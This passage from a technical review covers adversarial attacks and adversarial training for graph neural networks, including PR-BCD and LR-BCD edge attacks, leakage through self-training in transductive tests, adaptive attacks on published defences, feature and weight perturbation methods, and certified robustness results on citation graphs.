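1. Draw a random block of node pairs and set their variables to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on those variables only, then project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace those at zero with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the lowest half of the block.
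4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the values of those that remain.
5. Sample whole edges, as in the original attack.

Much of the selection happens in the projection. In the earlier example, it reduced (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4, 0), so PR-BCD would keep the first two pairs and replace the third. Apart from the memory the GNN itself needs, memory use depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible pairs.

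On Cora-ML, with 10% of edges changed, PGD on the full matrix lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. PR-BCD's smaller search therefore did not weaken the attack on this graph. A greedy variant, which flips whole edges as it goes instead of relaxing them, was stronger than both and lowered accuracy to 62.2%.

On the network of 169,000 papers, training a GCN and attacking it with PR-BCD took less than two minutes in total. On the product graph, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a network that doesn't use the edges. Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes, using a GNN designed for that scale.

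Sampling in blocks adds another source of uncertainty, because the attack never examines most of the possible changes. The network of 169,000 papers has about 14 billion pairs, so a block of a million covers less than 0.01 per cent of them. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on large graphs, though more rounds could make up for a small block. They left adversarial training with PR-BCD to later work because of the extra computation.

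PR-BCD has since become a standard attack, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends it to poisoning. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks under the same conditions, using nodes that the network had classified correctly. With one edge change per node on Cora, PR-BCD fooled a fixed GCN on 32.1% of these nodes, Nettack on 29.6% and PGD on 29.3%. When the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, Nettack overtook PR-BCD, with 33.5% against 32.8%, and PGD reached 31.7%.

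## How early graph results misled and what corrected them

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the attacker could only change links between papers that the network had already seen in training. A network can do well in this kind of test by memorising answers instead of learning to resist attacks. Gosch and colleagues showed that most of the reported gains came from leaked information about the test papers. They then tested adversarial training on papers the network had not seen, using a more flexible network and stricter limits on the attacker, and found that it helped.

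### Old papers and new papers

Suppose a library wants to sort the papers in Cora by topic. In transductive learning, the papers its program has to classify are already in the graph during training. In inductive learning, they are added afterwards, so the program trains without their words or citations.

Researchers designed the standard versions of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed for transductive learning. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graph networks. All eight used transductive learning and studied evasion attacks, which change the graph after training. In this setting, no new papers join the citation graph, so the attacker's changes are the only difference between the training and test graphs.

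### Perfect robustness from a saved copy

This set-up allows a trivial defence. The program saves a copy of the clean graph during training and uses it for every prediction, ignoring the current graph. Changes to the links then can't affect the output, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy for any network and any attack budget.

Gosch and colleagues prove that this defence also solves the min-max problem. The attacker can always choose to change nothing, so a network's worst-case error cannot be lower than its clean error. With the saved copy, the two errors are equal. A network with the lowest possible clean error therefore also has the lowest possible worst-case error, although it has not learned to resist attacks. The library could get the same protection by predicting every topic once and storing the predictions.

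Restoring the graph from a saved copy fails when a new paper arrives. The program could still undo changes to citations between old papers, but the copy has no record of the new paper's citations, so the program cannot distinguish genuine ones from those an attacker added. A saved copy also doesn't help against poisoning, because it would already contain the attacker's changes.

### Self-training and leaked answers

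Xu and colleagues did not save the graph, but they used self-training, which can have a similar effect:

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way on the labelled nodes of the clean graph.
2. Use it to predict a label for every unlabelled node. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second network from scratch on all the nodes, using real labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

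With adversarial training, the second network solves

min over θ of max over G′ of [ Σ L(f(G′)ᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ L(f(G′)ⱼ, ŷⱼ) ],

where G′ is an allowed altered graph and f(G′)ᵢ is the network's prediction for node i. The first sum covers the labelled nodes, with real labels y. The second covers the unlabelled nodes, with pseudo-labels ŷ that the first network predicted from the clean graph.

In transductive learning, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. The second network therefore trains on an answer for every test paper, derived from the clean graph. If an attacker later rewires a paper's citations, the network may still output the answer it was trained on, using only the paper's words to identify it.

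To find out how much this mattered, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with ordinary training, adversarial training alone, self-training alone, and both together. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even make the network less robust. They found the same pattern with other networks, with a smaller training budget, and on Citeseer.

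They also showed how far memorisation can go by training a more flexible network, GPRGNN, with pseudo-labels and an attacker who could change as many links as the graph contained. On Cora, its clean accuracy was 82.0%. Four attacks allowed the same number of changes never lowered accuracy below 80.6%, because the network had learned to classify each paper almost entirely from the paper's own words.

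### Defences tested with the wrong attacks

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence. Researchers usually computed an attack on an undefended GCN and then applied the altered graph to the defended network. Early tests of image defences also reused attacks computed on undefended models.

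*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested seven popular defences, chosen before any experiments were run, using attacks designed for each. One of them, Jaccard-GCN, deletes links between nodes whose features have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this can add only links that pass the filter. A first working attack on it took about half an hour.

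SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a simpler approximation that keeps only the main patterns, which removes most of the links that a standard attack adds. The adaptive attack, which took about three days, favours links that fit those patterns, such as links to nodes that already have many. It lowered accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% by changing 2% of the links.

The adaptive attacks reduced robustness by about 40% on average, as measured by a score that covers a range of attack budgets. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Two of them, GRAND and Soft Median, kept some of their advantage in some settings. The study left out adversarial training, so it neither supports nor refutes the results of Xu and colleagues, who had at least attacked their trained networks directly, but only on nodes that were present during training.

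### Learnable diffusion

A GCN may also be too rigid to benefit much from adversarial training. Training adjusts how the network combines features, but the weight it gives each neighbour depends only on how many links the two nodes have. If an attacker adds a link, information still flows through it with a weight that training cannot change.

GPRGNN separates the two jobs. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features X into class scores H, without using the links. The model then spreads these scores through the graph and calculates

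softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ_K Â^K H ).

Â is the normalised table of links from the GCN formula. Multiplying by it once mixes in the scores of direct neighbours, multiplying twice reaches nodes two links away, and so on up to K = 10. Softmax turns the result into probabilities. Training sets the coefficients γ, which may be negative and determine how much the model relies on near and distant nodes. With γ₀ = 1 and the rest at zero, the links have no effect on the model's predictions.

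In the earlier four-paper example, an attacker linked paper 2 to a physics paper and thereby changed the prediction for paper 1, two links away from the physics paper. That network used only the two-step term. Suppose the coefficients are instead 0.3 for the paper itself, 0.6 for one step and 0.1 for two:

| | Own words | One step | Two steps | Weighted sum | Predicted topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
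| Original graph | (1, 1) | (0.91, 0.50) | (0.92, 0.42) | (0.94, 0.64) | Biology |
| With a link from 2 to 4 | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.50) | (0.77, 0.88) | (0.89, 0.69) | Biology |

The physics words reach paper 1 only through the two-step term, which now has little weight, so the prediction stays the same. An attacker could still change the prediction by linking papers 1 and 4 directly. Adversarial training fits the coefficients to keep the loss low when the attacker can choose among all such links.

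### Limits for each node

Earlier attacks limited only the total number of changes in the graph. Gosch and colleagues calculate that a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows 798 changes. The average node has only 5.68 edges and most have fewer than three, so an attacker can replace every edge of many nodes. When Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD, the large-scale version of the PGD attack, with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes it made the model misclassify had more changed edges than original edges.

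If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations with citations of physics papers, "physics" may be the paper's correct class. In earlier work on artificial graphs, where the true class probabilities are known, Gosch and three colleagues had found that changing more links than a node originally had usually changes its correct class. The same problem arose with the CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer showed the labelled object after an attack.

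The new attack, LR-BCD, adds a separate limit on changes at each node, usually half the node's number of links, rounded down. Finding the nearest point that satisfies thousands of overlapping limits is very hard, so LR-BCD replaces the exact projection with a greedy one. It sorts the proposed changes by value and accepts each one only if the total limit and the limits of both end nodes allow it.

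For example, suppose the attacker may make two changes in total but only one at node A. The proposed changes are A–B with value 0.9, A–C with 0.7 and D–E with 0.4. The program accepts A–B, rejects A–C because A has used up its budget, and accepts D–E. The attack's last step treats every accepted change as a whole change, so LR-BCD doesn't need the random sampling that PGD and PR-BCD use to turn fractional values into links.

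Without the local limits, LR-BCD was about as strong as PR-BCD, so the greedy shortcut seems to weaken the attack only slightly. The limits are somewhat arbitrary. A node with one link has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot change its links, and a node with two or three links can have only one changed. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose the best limits and leave the choice to experts on each application.

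The limits also affected what GPRGNN learned. When it trained against PR-BCD, the coefficients γ₀ and γ₂ became large, γ₄ somewhat less so, and those for odd numbers of steps fell close to zero. After two steps, a node's information has travelled to its neighbours and back, so the even terms carry much of the node's own information. The network had largely stopped using neighbouring nodes, which protects it but defeats the purpose of a graph network. When it trained against LR-BCD, the coefficients kept roughly the same pattern as in ordinary training. The same difference appeared on all four citation graphs tested.

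Even so, training against PR-BCD lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points compared with training against LR-BCD. Self-training may partly explain the small loss, since the pseudo-labels contain some of what the first network learned from the links.

### Results on new nodes

For the inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues removed a tenth of the nodes from the graph before training and added them back for the attack. They trained with a budget of 20% and combined adversarial training with self-training. Self-training could no longer leak answers because the test nodes were absent during training.

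On Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN had 73.7% clean accuracy and 70.1% under the LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget. An ordinary GCN had 72.0% and 45.3%. The budget is a share of the attacked nodes' links. The attack targeted a tenth of the nodes, so a 25% budget comes to about 2.5% of all links in the graph.

The table gives accuracy under this attack on four citation graphs, in per cent. "Both" means self-training plus adversarial training against LR-BCD.

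| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, self-training | GCN, both | GPRGNN, ordinary | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 52.8 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

These figures separate three sources of robustness. Of the 24.8-point gap between the two networks on Citeseer, 5.5 points came from the change of network, 12.9 from self-training and 6.4 from adversarial training. Self-training still contributed more than adversarial training on both Citeseer and Cora. On PubMed, adversarial training contributed the most, with 12.9 points.

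Adversarial training added only 1.0 to 3.6 points to the GCN but 2.4 to 12.9 points to GPRGNN. This supports the idea that fixed neighbour weights limit how much a network can gain from adversarial training. The results are averages over three random data splits, with standard errors of up to 4.2 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison on Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.6% accuracy under the same attack and budget, compared with 59.7% for GRAND and 57.1% for Soft Median. Those two defences had partly withstood the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

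On all four citation graphs, the adversarially trained GPRGNN also had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary GCN, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Mujkanovic and colleagues had likewise found that more accurate defences tended to be more robust. Squirrel, a graph whose links often join nodes of different classes, was an exception. On it, the trained GPRGNN had higher accuracy under attack than the GCN (33.8% versus 15.8%) but lower clean accuracy (37.8% versus 42.0%).

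Models were also more robust to an attack when they had been trained against it. On Citeseer with a 25% attack budget, the GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD had 70.1% accuracy under LR-BCD, compared with 68.5% for the one trained against PR-BCD. Under PR-BCD, their accuracies were 60.9% and 64.3%, respectively.

### Certified accuracy

Testing a model with attacks cannot guarantee that it is robust, so Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. To make each copy, they deleted each existing link with probability 0.6 and added each missing link with probability 0.01. If the vote is clear enough, a statistical calculation guarantees that adding or deleting a given number of links cannot change the result. They used 100,000 copies and a significance level of 5%.

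The table shows the share of Citeseer nodes with a correct and guaranteed prediction:

| Network | No changes | Up to 3 added links | Up to 5 deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

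The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network on its own. The random changes alone cut the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%, so much of the gap reflects tolerance of noise. A network that ignored the links would pass every such test, which may be why training against PR-BCD gives the highest figures in the last two columns.

### Smaller gains on a large graph

On arXiv, the citation network of 169,000 papers, adversarial training helped much less. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy, with a training budget of 5%:

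| Training | No attack | LR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| Against LR-BCD | 70.9% | 55.9% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| Against PR-BCD | 70.3% | 55.5% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 44.4% |

Training the network against LR-BCD raised its accuracy under that attack by about one point and lowered its clean accuracy by one point. Training it against PR-BCD lowered its accuracy under PR-BCD, by 5.9 points at the larger budget. APPNP, a similar network with fixed coefficients, gained more from training against LR-BCD. Its accuracy under LR-BCD with a 10% budget rose from 48.4% to 54.0%, although its clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

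Gosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the arXiv graph, where changing 1% or 2% of the edges does a lot of damage. They also could not use self-training, which had provided much of the robustness on the smaller graphs, because every training node in arXiv has a real label.

They also report that training with a 10% budget doubled the number of changes needed to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links. The gain in the table looks smaller because accuracy falls slowly at these budgets. Doubling the LR-BCD budget from 5% to 10% lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 2.3 points, so a small gain in accuracy can correspond to many extra changes.

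### Structure attacks since 2023

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism of transductive tests and tried to improve the training. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, changed what the attacker maximises. They noticed that attacks increase some of the singular values of the table of links, which measure the strength of the main patterns in it. Their attacker therefore maximises

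L(θ, A′) + c · (σ_a + … + σ_b),

where A′ is the altered table, the σ are its singular values in a chosen range, and c is a weight.

Suppose a graph has four nodes and two separate links, A–B and C–D. All four singular values are 1, so they add up to 4. Adding the link B–C changes them to about 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62, which add up to 4.47. The sum of their squares is always twice the number of links, so any attack that mainly adds links will tend to raise the singular values, whether or not it fools the network. The added term may therefore be a loose guide to damage. Even so, the method is reportedly more accurate than earlier adversarial training on seven datasets, both with and without an attack.

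*Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), moves the min-max problem from the training loop into the network's layers. The layers smooth each node's features towards those of its neighbours, while an imagined attacker changes the link weights to make the smoothed features fit the graph as badly as possible. If the attacker's budget limits the overall size of the change, a formula gives the worst case, so PGD is unnecessary. This attacker can make fractional changes to the link weight between any pair of nodes, which no real attacker could do. To defend against edge attacks, the paper also lets the worst-case term added to the links outweigh the original links, so that similarity between features determines the link weights. This idea comes from GNNGuard, one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness under adaptive attacks.

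*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) extended adversarial training to graph transformers, in which every node can use information from every other node. These networks often represent links in a form that has no useful gradient, such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. Path lengths are whole numbers, so PGD cannot change them by small amounts.

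The solution is a version of each network that also accepts fractional links and gives the original answer when every link is either fully present or absent. For shortest paths, a link with probability 0.5 counts as 2 steps and one with probability 0.1 as 10 steps, so an unlikely link hardly shortens any path. If a path's length falls between two whole numbers of steps, this version blends the values the network has learned for those two numbers.

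One study tested five graph transformers on graphs that were not in their training data. One task was to detect fake news from graphs of how a story spread through retweets. The attacker added existing users from other graphs as retweeters. Changing 2% of the links halved the accuracy of some networks, and a plain GCN was sometimes considerably more robust than the transformers. On artificial clustered graphs, the transformers were more robust than simpler networks when the attacker could change only a small share of the links.

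An adaptive attack can also be too weak. On a set of discussion threads, the attack designed for SAN, a transformer, did less damage than changes computed on a GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that the approximation in their attack made the gradients noisy. They also report that adversarial training with the new attacks improved robustness substantially, in some cases well beyond that of simpler graph networks. This fits the earlier finding that flexible networks gain more from adversarial training.

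Both of the older problems persist in recent tests. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences, but they used a transductive setting and excluded attacks designed against particular defences. On Cora, with one changed link per node and networks that stayed fixed after training, the best attack fooled GNNGuard on 8.4% of the nodes, and a simple attack that used no gradients fooled it on 6.3%. Against an undefended GCN, the best attack fooled 32.1% and the simple one 13.2%. The attacks may look so similar against GNNGuard because none was designed against it.

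The benchmark also shows that the choice of test nodes can distort results. Nodes with many links are harder to fool, and many earlier studies tested few of them, which made attacks look stronger than they were. Ngo and colleagues therefore included the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links in each test.

When nodes carry text, such as product descriptions, an attacker can change both the text and the links. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports one test in which the graph network GraphSAGE had 85.0% accuracy on clean data. Changing only the text lowered accuracy to 73.9%, changing only the links lowered it to 76.4%, and changing both lowered it to 54.7%, a larger drop than the other two added together. Training against changed links alone would cover only part of that threat.

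*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) lets the network look up relevant nodes anywhere in the graph instead of relying on each node's neighbours. Under an edge attack called SGA, the network's accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 84.5% on four datasets, while that of standard graph networks collapsed. Because the network depends less on edges, an attacker would have more reason to change the text it retrieves.

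## Perturbing node features and weights in graph networks

Xu et al. and Gosch et al. trained graph networks on altered links. From 2019, other researchers kept every link and perturbed quantities that can change by small amounts, such as node features, the network's weights or the values in its hidden layers. The attacker can then take ordinary gradient steps without having to round fractional links to whole ones. Most of this work was meant to improve accuracy on clean data. Several papers also claim robustness, but few include tests against changed links.

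### Penalising disagreement between neighbours

Graph networks rely on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, designed an attacker who changes a node's features so that its prediction differs as much as possible from those of its neighbours. Their method, GraphAT, solves

min over θ of [ L(θ) + β Σᵢ Σⱼ d( f(xᵢ + rᵢ), f(xⱼ) ) ].

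L is the ordinary loss on the labelled nodes, and β is a weight. The second sum covers the neighbours j of node i. Here x stands for a node's features and f for the class probabilities the network predicts. The function d measures how far apart two predictions are, for instance with the KL divergence used in TRADES. The perturbation rᵢ is the one of length at most ε that most increases node i's part of the sum. GraphAT approximates it with one gradient step scaled to length ε, as APR does. Xiangnan He and Tat-Seng Chua worked on both methods.

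This attacker tries to increase the divergence between a node's prediction and its neighbours' predictions, not to cause errors. Suppose the network gives a paper a probability of 0.8 for biology and its only neighbour 0.7, with physics as the other class. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.026. If the attacker can move the 0.8 by 0.1 either way, moving it to 0.9 raises the divergence to 0.116, while moving it to 0.7 lowers it to zero. The attacker therefore chooses 0.9, even if the paper is about biology. Because the penalty needs no labels, it also covers the unlabelled nodes.

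Feng and colleagues tested GraphAT on Citeseer, Cora and NELL, a graph of entities and the relations between them. They also tried virtual adversarial training (VAT), which perturbs a node's features to change the node's own prediction and ignores its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN in per cent:

| Training | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
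| VAT | 72.4 | 79.3 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| GraphAT and VAT | 73.7 | 82.6 | 64.7 |

Only 3.6% of nodes were labelled on Citeseer and 5.2% on Cora. Adversarial training had also improved clean accuracy on images when labels were scarce. The combined method helped most on nodes with only one or two links. The comparison has no run with the same penalty but no perturbation, so some of GraphAT's gain may come simply from making predictions for neighbouring nodes more similar.

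To test robustness, Feng and colleagues attacked the trained networks with GraphAT's feature perturbations. On Citeseer, accuracy fell by 21.1% with ordinary training and by 4.1% with GraphAT. On Cora, it fell by 6.6% and 1.6% respectively. This is again the one-step attack used in training, and it does not change the graph's links.

### FLAG

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, used feature perturbations purely to improve accuracy. They wanted an equivalent of the cropped and mirrored pictures that help image classifiers generalise. Their method, FLAG, works as follows:

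1. Add random noise between −α and α to every node feature.
2. Run the network on the altered features and calculate the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network once, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. Store the gradient for the weights.
4. Move each feature's perturbation by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Return to step 2 until the network has made M passes, then update the weights once with the average of the stored gradients.

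Kong and colleagues set M to 3, so FLAG trains on three perturbations. With the same number of gradient calculations, PGD would take two steps and train only on the final perturbation. Free adversarial training also reuses each backward pass, but it updates the weights every time, so each perturbation is applied to a network that has already changed. FLAG avoids this by updating the weights only after the third pass. In node classification, it also takes larger steps on unlabelled nodes than on labelled ones.

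FLAG does not use projection or set an explicit ε, although three passes cannot move a feature by more than 3α. Kong and colleagues dropped the limit because large perturbations can help a model generalise and nobody has established how large a change to a node's features would be noticeable. Without a stated perturbation set, there is no specific robustness claim that an attack could refute.

They tested it on the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large graphs with fixed data splits. GAT is a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GIN is a network often used to classify whole graphs. Higher is better on every measure:

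| Dataset and measure | Network | Ordinary | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products, accuracy | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| ogbn-products, accuracy | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 |
| ogbn-proteins, ROC-AUC | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 |
| ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 | GCN | 37.07 | 51.41 |
| ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 | GraphSAGE | 53.90 | 63.31 |
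| ogbg-molhiv, ROC-AUC | GIN | 75.58 | 76.54 |

Most of FLAG's gains were below one point. The large gains on ogbl-ddi, where models predict missing links between drugs, had standard deviations of 4 to 6 points over ten runs. FLAG made two networks worse on ogbn-proteins, which has no node features, so researchers build them by averaging the features of each node's links.

On ogbn-products, training GAT with a stronger attack, eight-step PGD, reached 80.96% accuracy, less than FLAG with three passes, and free training brought no gain. Kong and colleagues attribute FLAG's better result to its mixture of small and large perturbations. When they reduced the number of epochs so that FLAG took 91 minutes, against 88 for ordinary training, it still reached 80.64%.

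Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on images but can improve it on graphs. Kong and colleagues conjecture that this difference depends more on the data than on the network. Node features are often discrete, such as a list of which words a paper contains. In a test on Cora, FGSM training improved a GCN on the original word features but began to harm it as they added more random noise to make the features continuous. FLAG also improved plain networks that ignore the links, so the graph structure cannot be the whole explanation. They acknowledge having no theory for the effect.

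### Weight perturbation

Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, looked for flat minima by perturbing the weights, as sharpness-aware minimisation does. They limited each layer's perturbation to ρ times the norm of its weights, so that simply scaling up the weights would not weaken the attack.

The standard method failed at large budgets. An ordinary GCN had 84.1% accuracy on Cora, but with weight perturbation, accuracy fell to 41.2% at ρ = 0.5 and 29.2% at ρ = 1. Wu and colleagues explain that perturbed weights can be so large that the network's probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, which makes the gradient vanish. This explanation seems incomplete. It fits nodes the perturbed network classifies correctly, but cross-entropy has a large gradient when a network is confidently wrong.

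Their remedy, WT-AWP, perturbs only the first of the two layers and keeps part of the ordinary loss:

λ L(θ + δ*) + (1 − λ) L(θ).

Here δ* is the perturbation found with one gradient step. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0.7, accuracy on Cora rose to 85.2%. On Citeseer, WT-AWP raised a GCN from 73.4% to 74.5%, and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, from 95.0% to 95.3%. These gains, averaged over 200 runs, are small but statistically significant. Five gradient steps worked no better than one. *CAP* (2021) perturbs weights and features together, also to reduce overfitting.

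### Perturbing the hidden layers

A hidden layer of a graph network is continuous, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) notes that it contains information from both the links and the features. For this reason, an earlier method perturbed the first hidden layer. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PerturbEmbedding, which extends the idea to every hidden layer.

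One argument for perturbing a layer's output directly is that this includes perturbing the links, features or weights as special cases. Without its activation function, a layer computes H = AXW, where A is the links, X the features and W the weights. Changing the links by Δ adds ΔXW to H, and changing the features or weights also adds a term to H, so a perturbation of H can reproduce the effect of all three.

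The algebra is right, but it does not show how large the perturbation of H must be. In the four-paper example, the new link to the physics paper moved paper 2's vector from (1.15, 0.41) to (0.96, 1.77) after one layer. This distance of 1.37 is more than the original vector's length of 1.22, so training on small perturbations of H would not cover this link.

PerturbEmbedding comes in two versions. One adds random noise, and the other trains a second network to generate perturbations that raise the loss. Yang and colleagues tested both with GCN, GAT and LINKX, which processes links and features separately before combining them. For GCN and GAT, they perturbed only the first layer's output. The table gives the GCN's clean accuracy in per cent:

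| Dataset | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | 82.10 | 82.98 | 82.72 |
| Chameleon | 64.56 | 67.85 | 68.51 |
| Squirrel | 50.72 | 51.12 | 56.52 |
| Film | 29.14 | 30.25 | 29.38 |
| Cora | 87.28 | 88.13 | 87.81 |
| Citeseer | 76.68 | 78.02 | 78.63 |
| PubMed | 87.38 | 87.99 | 87.90 |

Across the three networks and seven datasets, random noise did better than adversarial perturbation in 11 cases and worse in 10. Adversarial perturbation added little beyond random noise except on Squirrel with the GCN, so most of the improvement seems to be the ordinary benefit of training on noisy data.

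Yang and colleagues compare PerturbEmbedding with other methods using the better of its two versions for each dataset, which favours it. The rival methods also did surprisingly badly. Weight perturbation, for example, lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer by 0.6 points, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a gain of one point. Different data splits may explain some of this, as may poor tuning.

### Feature training under edge attacks

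Training on perturbed features can protect against an attacker who changes features. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) assumes a stated limit on how much an attacker can change node attributes, and calculates which predictions the attacker provably cannot alter. Training against this attacker made networks up to four times as robust. This result does not show whether training on perturbed features also protects against changed links.

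Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, argue that training on feature perturbations also covers small edge perturbations. They base this on a network without activation functions, for which they derive a change to the features that has the same effect as a given change to the edges.

But adding a whole link is not a small perturbation. In the four-paper example, the papers contain 1, 0, 0 and 4 physics words. Matching the new link's effect on every paper after one layer would require changing these counts to 4.33, −4.08, 3.33 and 2. Matching only its effect on paper 2's physics score would still require adding about 1.2 physics words to each of the first three papers.

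Wang and colleagues also ran a direct test, using GraphSAGE on a graph of 233,000 Reddit posts. The attacker changed links to fool groups of 128 nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | No attack | 50 links changed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 47.8 | 35.3 |
| On perturbed features | 86.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| On perturbed links | 91.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 69.7 |

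The network trained on perturbed features resisted attacks on links about as well as the one trained on perturbed links, but its clean accuracy was 7.8 points below that of the ordinary network. On Cora, training on perturbed features gave much weaker protection, with 51% accuracy under attack, compared with 69% for training on perturbed links and 41% for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the type of feature matters, since Reddit's features are continuous and Cora's are discrete. If so, perturbing discrete features may be more likely to produce the accuracy gains that Kong and colleagues describe, while perturbing continuous features may be more likely to protect against attacks.

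There are two reasons for caution about the Reddit result. The training also used predicted labels for unlabelled nodes, which Gosch and colleagues later found to be the main source of robustness in similar tests on Cora. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had yet designed an attack for networks such as GraphSAGE that sample neighbours at random, so a stronger attack might have done more damage.

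Weight perturbation gave little protection beyond its gain in clean accuracy. When PGD changed 5% of the links in Cora after training, WT-AWP raised a GCN's accuracy from 79.9% to 81.0%, about the same gain as without an attack. On Polblogs, however, WT-AWP raised accuracy from 72.9% to 75.1% with 10% of links changed, a gain of 2.2 points compared with 0.2 on the clean graph. Wu and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to calculate guarantees on Cora. WT-AWP increased the share of nodes with a guaranteed correct prediction against changes to features, but left it about the same against changes to links.

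Yang and colleagues conclude that PerturbEmbedding improves robustness. They added random links to Citeseer and Chameleon, and used PGD and a poisoning attack called Metattack to change 5% of links in three datasets. They present these results only as charts, without accuracy figures. None of the attacks accounts for the random noise or the generator used in training.

Kong and colleagues did not test FLAG against attacks, but other researchers have used it as a defence. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) studies attackers who add new nodes, with their own features and links, after training. The test nodes were absent during training, which rules out the saved-copy defence. The study reports that FLAG improved both clean accuracy and robustness. Many of its strongest defences include FLAG, along with layer normalisation and filters that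 remove links between dissimilar nodes.

In one test, the attacker added 120 nodes to the arXiv citation network to make the model misclassify 800 chosen papers. The best of these combined defences had 72.1% accuracy without an attack and kept at least 70% when the attacker did not disguise the new nodes. When the attacker made the new nodes resemble their neighbours, accuracy fell to 39.5%, below the 52.5% of a network that ignores links. The 70% therefore depended largely on the new nodes being easy to recognise as dissimilar to their neighbours, and it is unclear how much FLAG contributed.
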